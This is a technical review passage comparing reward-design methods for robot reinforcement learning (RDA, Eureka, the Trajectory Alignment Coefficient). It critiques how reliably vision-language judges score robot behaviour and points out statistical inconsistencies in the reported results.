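Lee and colleagues tested RDA on four HumanoidBench tasks and on 12 tasks from ManiSkill, where a robot arm handles objects on a table. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. To measure *alignment*, they gave GPT-4.1 the instruction and videos of the trained policy, and it rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched. They then rescaled the ratings to lie between 0 and 1:

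| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written, with shaping | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success test only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

For the human-written rewards on HumanoidBench, the paper's text gives 0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success, but its figure gives 0.16 and 0.05. The figure's values, shown here, match the averages of the results for individual tasks.

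On the package task, RDA's alignment was 0.30 after the first round and rose to 0.68 by the end of the search. Success was already complete after one or two rounds, so a search that looked only at success would have had no reason to continue. Eureka's alignment on this task was 0.28. On the original scale, RDA's final score is about 3.7 out of 5, between "partially correct" and "mostly correct". (The paper describes dividing the ratings by 5, but that could not produce the scores below 0.2 that it reports, so a rating of 1 must have become 0.)

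Results for the four humanoid tasks were uneven:

| Task | RDA alignment | Eureka alignment | RDA success | Eureka success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Door | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The project's web page, *RDA*, describes RDA as the only method to solve the package task. That is true only if solving the task includes following the instruction, since Eureka passed the benchmark's test in 95% of attempts.

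Success and alignment could also differ on the simpler ManiSkill tasks. When the arm had to lift a peg and stand it upright, Eureka's policies always succeeded but scored only 0.46 for alignment. RDA did worse than Eureka on both measures when the arm had to insert a peg from the side. RDA's higher average success on ManiSkill comes from the charger task, which no other method solved. Without that task, Eureka would average 0.95 and RDA 0.92.

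### What the video contributed

To find out which parts of RDA mattered, Lee and colleagues added them to Eureka one at a time. The results are averages over the package and charger tasks:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also starting each round from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also analysing the films | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also splitting the task into subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

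Analysing the films accounts for nearly all the improvement in alignment. But along with the images, GPT-5 receives the reward values at every step and an explicit request to look for unintended behaviour, whereas Eureka's prompt contains only a request for higher success. Giving GPT-5 the same request and reward values without the images would show how much of the improvement comes from the images.

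Recorded data may matter a great deal when a model judges behaviour. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, GPT-4.1 compared pairs of racing agents. It agreed with people who knew the game 74% of the time when it had both video and recorded driving data, 71% with the data alone and 63% with video alone. People agreed with each other 79% of the time.

The benefit of subtasks is less certain. The table lists a success rate of 1.00 for full RDA, but its rates on the individual tasks, 1.00 for the package and 0.67 for the charger, average 0.84. If 0.84 is right, splitting the task into subtasks barely improved either measure.

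RDA also depended on having several candidates to choose from. With one candidate per round instead of eight, alignment fell from 0.84 to 0.46 and success from 1.00 to 0.20.

### How far to trust the judge

The basketball result is a reason to doubt the alignment scores. RDA's robot never scored a basket, yet GPT-4.1 gave it full marks, which it was instructed to give only to attempts that achieve every goal. Lee and colleagues report that rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it, so GPT-4.1 may have been rating a good catch. This one task accounts for more than half of RDA's lead over Eureka in alignment on HumanoidBench. Without it, the averages would be 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka.

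Lee and colleagues do not compare GPT-4.1's ratings with human ratings. Tests of other models suggest that a judge's accuracy depends on what it has to see. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts to handle objects. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact.

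A model should recognise a throw fairly reliably because it is visible in the package's movement. Judging whether both palms are pressing on the package is probably easier than judging whether a small part is fully inserted, but a model may still confuse touching with hovering, which the revised reward also fails to distinguish.

Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a vision-language model that accepted 61 of 101 failed robot runs as successes. By contrast, the judge in *OSCAR* (2026) wrongly accepted only 10% of failures but missed about a third of the successes.

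Accepting failures is a particular problem for RDA because RDA selects the rewards whose policies GPT-5 scores highest. Some of these policies may score well because they look right from the camera's angle. In one example from the review, success rose by 10.2 percentage points after training against an imperfect judge, but failures from handling the wrong object rose by 10.9. With the simulator's own success signal, such failures rose by only 1.6 points. Using GPT-4.1 for the final ratings gives some protection, but it may share GPT-5's blind spots.

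The comparison between RDA and Eureka rests on few independent results. Each had three training seeds per task. Eureka's success rate of 0.33 in basketball could come from a single seed, and that task accounts for most of its lead in success rate on HumanoidBench. Lee and colleagues describe 60 alignment ratings per task, but all 64 scores they list for individual tasks are multiples of 1/24 after rounding. Averaging six ratings would produce this pattern, which would almost never arise from averaging 60 separate ratings.

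HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them. Their short version for the package task asks the robot to "maintain contact" and does not mention hands, so a robot that pushes with its torso follows it. A longer version in the appendix requires both hands, and the same behaviour fails it. The benchmark's designers wrote their reward before either version existed, so the reward's low alignment score partly reflects requirements they never had. Its low success rate is a fairer criticism, because the success test comes from the benchmark itself.

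### Checking a reward against a ranking of attempts

RDA discovers a bad reward only after training a policy on it. A cheaper check is to take existing recordings, ask a person to rank them, and calculate whether the reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure for this called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

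$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs of recordings that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a person ranks four attempts at the package task, from best to worst: a careful push, a push with the torso, a throw, and standing still. An undiscounted reward of 1 for success ties the three deliveries and ranks them above standing still. The two rankings agree on three pairs and the reward ties the other three, so the coefficient is 3/√18, or about 0.71. With discounting, if the throw is fastest and the careful push slowest, the reward reverses the person's order of the three deliveries. The rankings then agree on three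 pairs and disagree on three, so the coefficient falls to 0.

If the recordings included only the careful push and standing still, the same reward would score a perfect 1. As with CRWM's test on recorded attempts, a reward can pass if nobody has recorded the behaviour it wrongly favours. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviour from policies partly trained on different rewards. They also prove that adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change the coefficient, provided the recordings in each pair have the same distribution of starting states and episodes have no time limit.

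One study tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between two rewards for the food-and-water grid. Eleven practitioners picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. But the ranking of recordings came from the task's performance measure, so the study did not test the coefficient with the less consistent rankings a person might give.

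In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a person's rankings and asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when trained on rewards from participants who saw the coefficient, and in 20% when trained on rewards from those who didn't. With only five or six people per group, both averages are imprecise. Participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it saved little work.

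The Gran Turismo system uses a version of this check to reduce the number of training runs. In each round, a language model writes ten rewards, and the system trains agents only on the five that agree best with earlier comparisons between agents. In a separate test, the check needed about 100 comparisons to predict which rewards would train better agents. Each search collected only 40, ten in each of four rounds, so the check probably made little difference.

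Comments from a person made a much larger difference. The goal was to win races with good sportsmanship, and a final agent counted as valid if it kept its collisions and time off the track within limits based on GT Sophy, an agent trained on an expert-written reward. When a person commented on the best agent after each round, all ten searches produced a valid agent. When a language model wrote the comments, only three did. With a person's comments, even a simpler method that tried one reward per round produced a valid agent in eight of ten searches.
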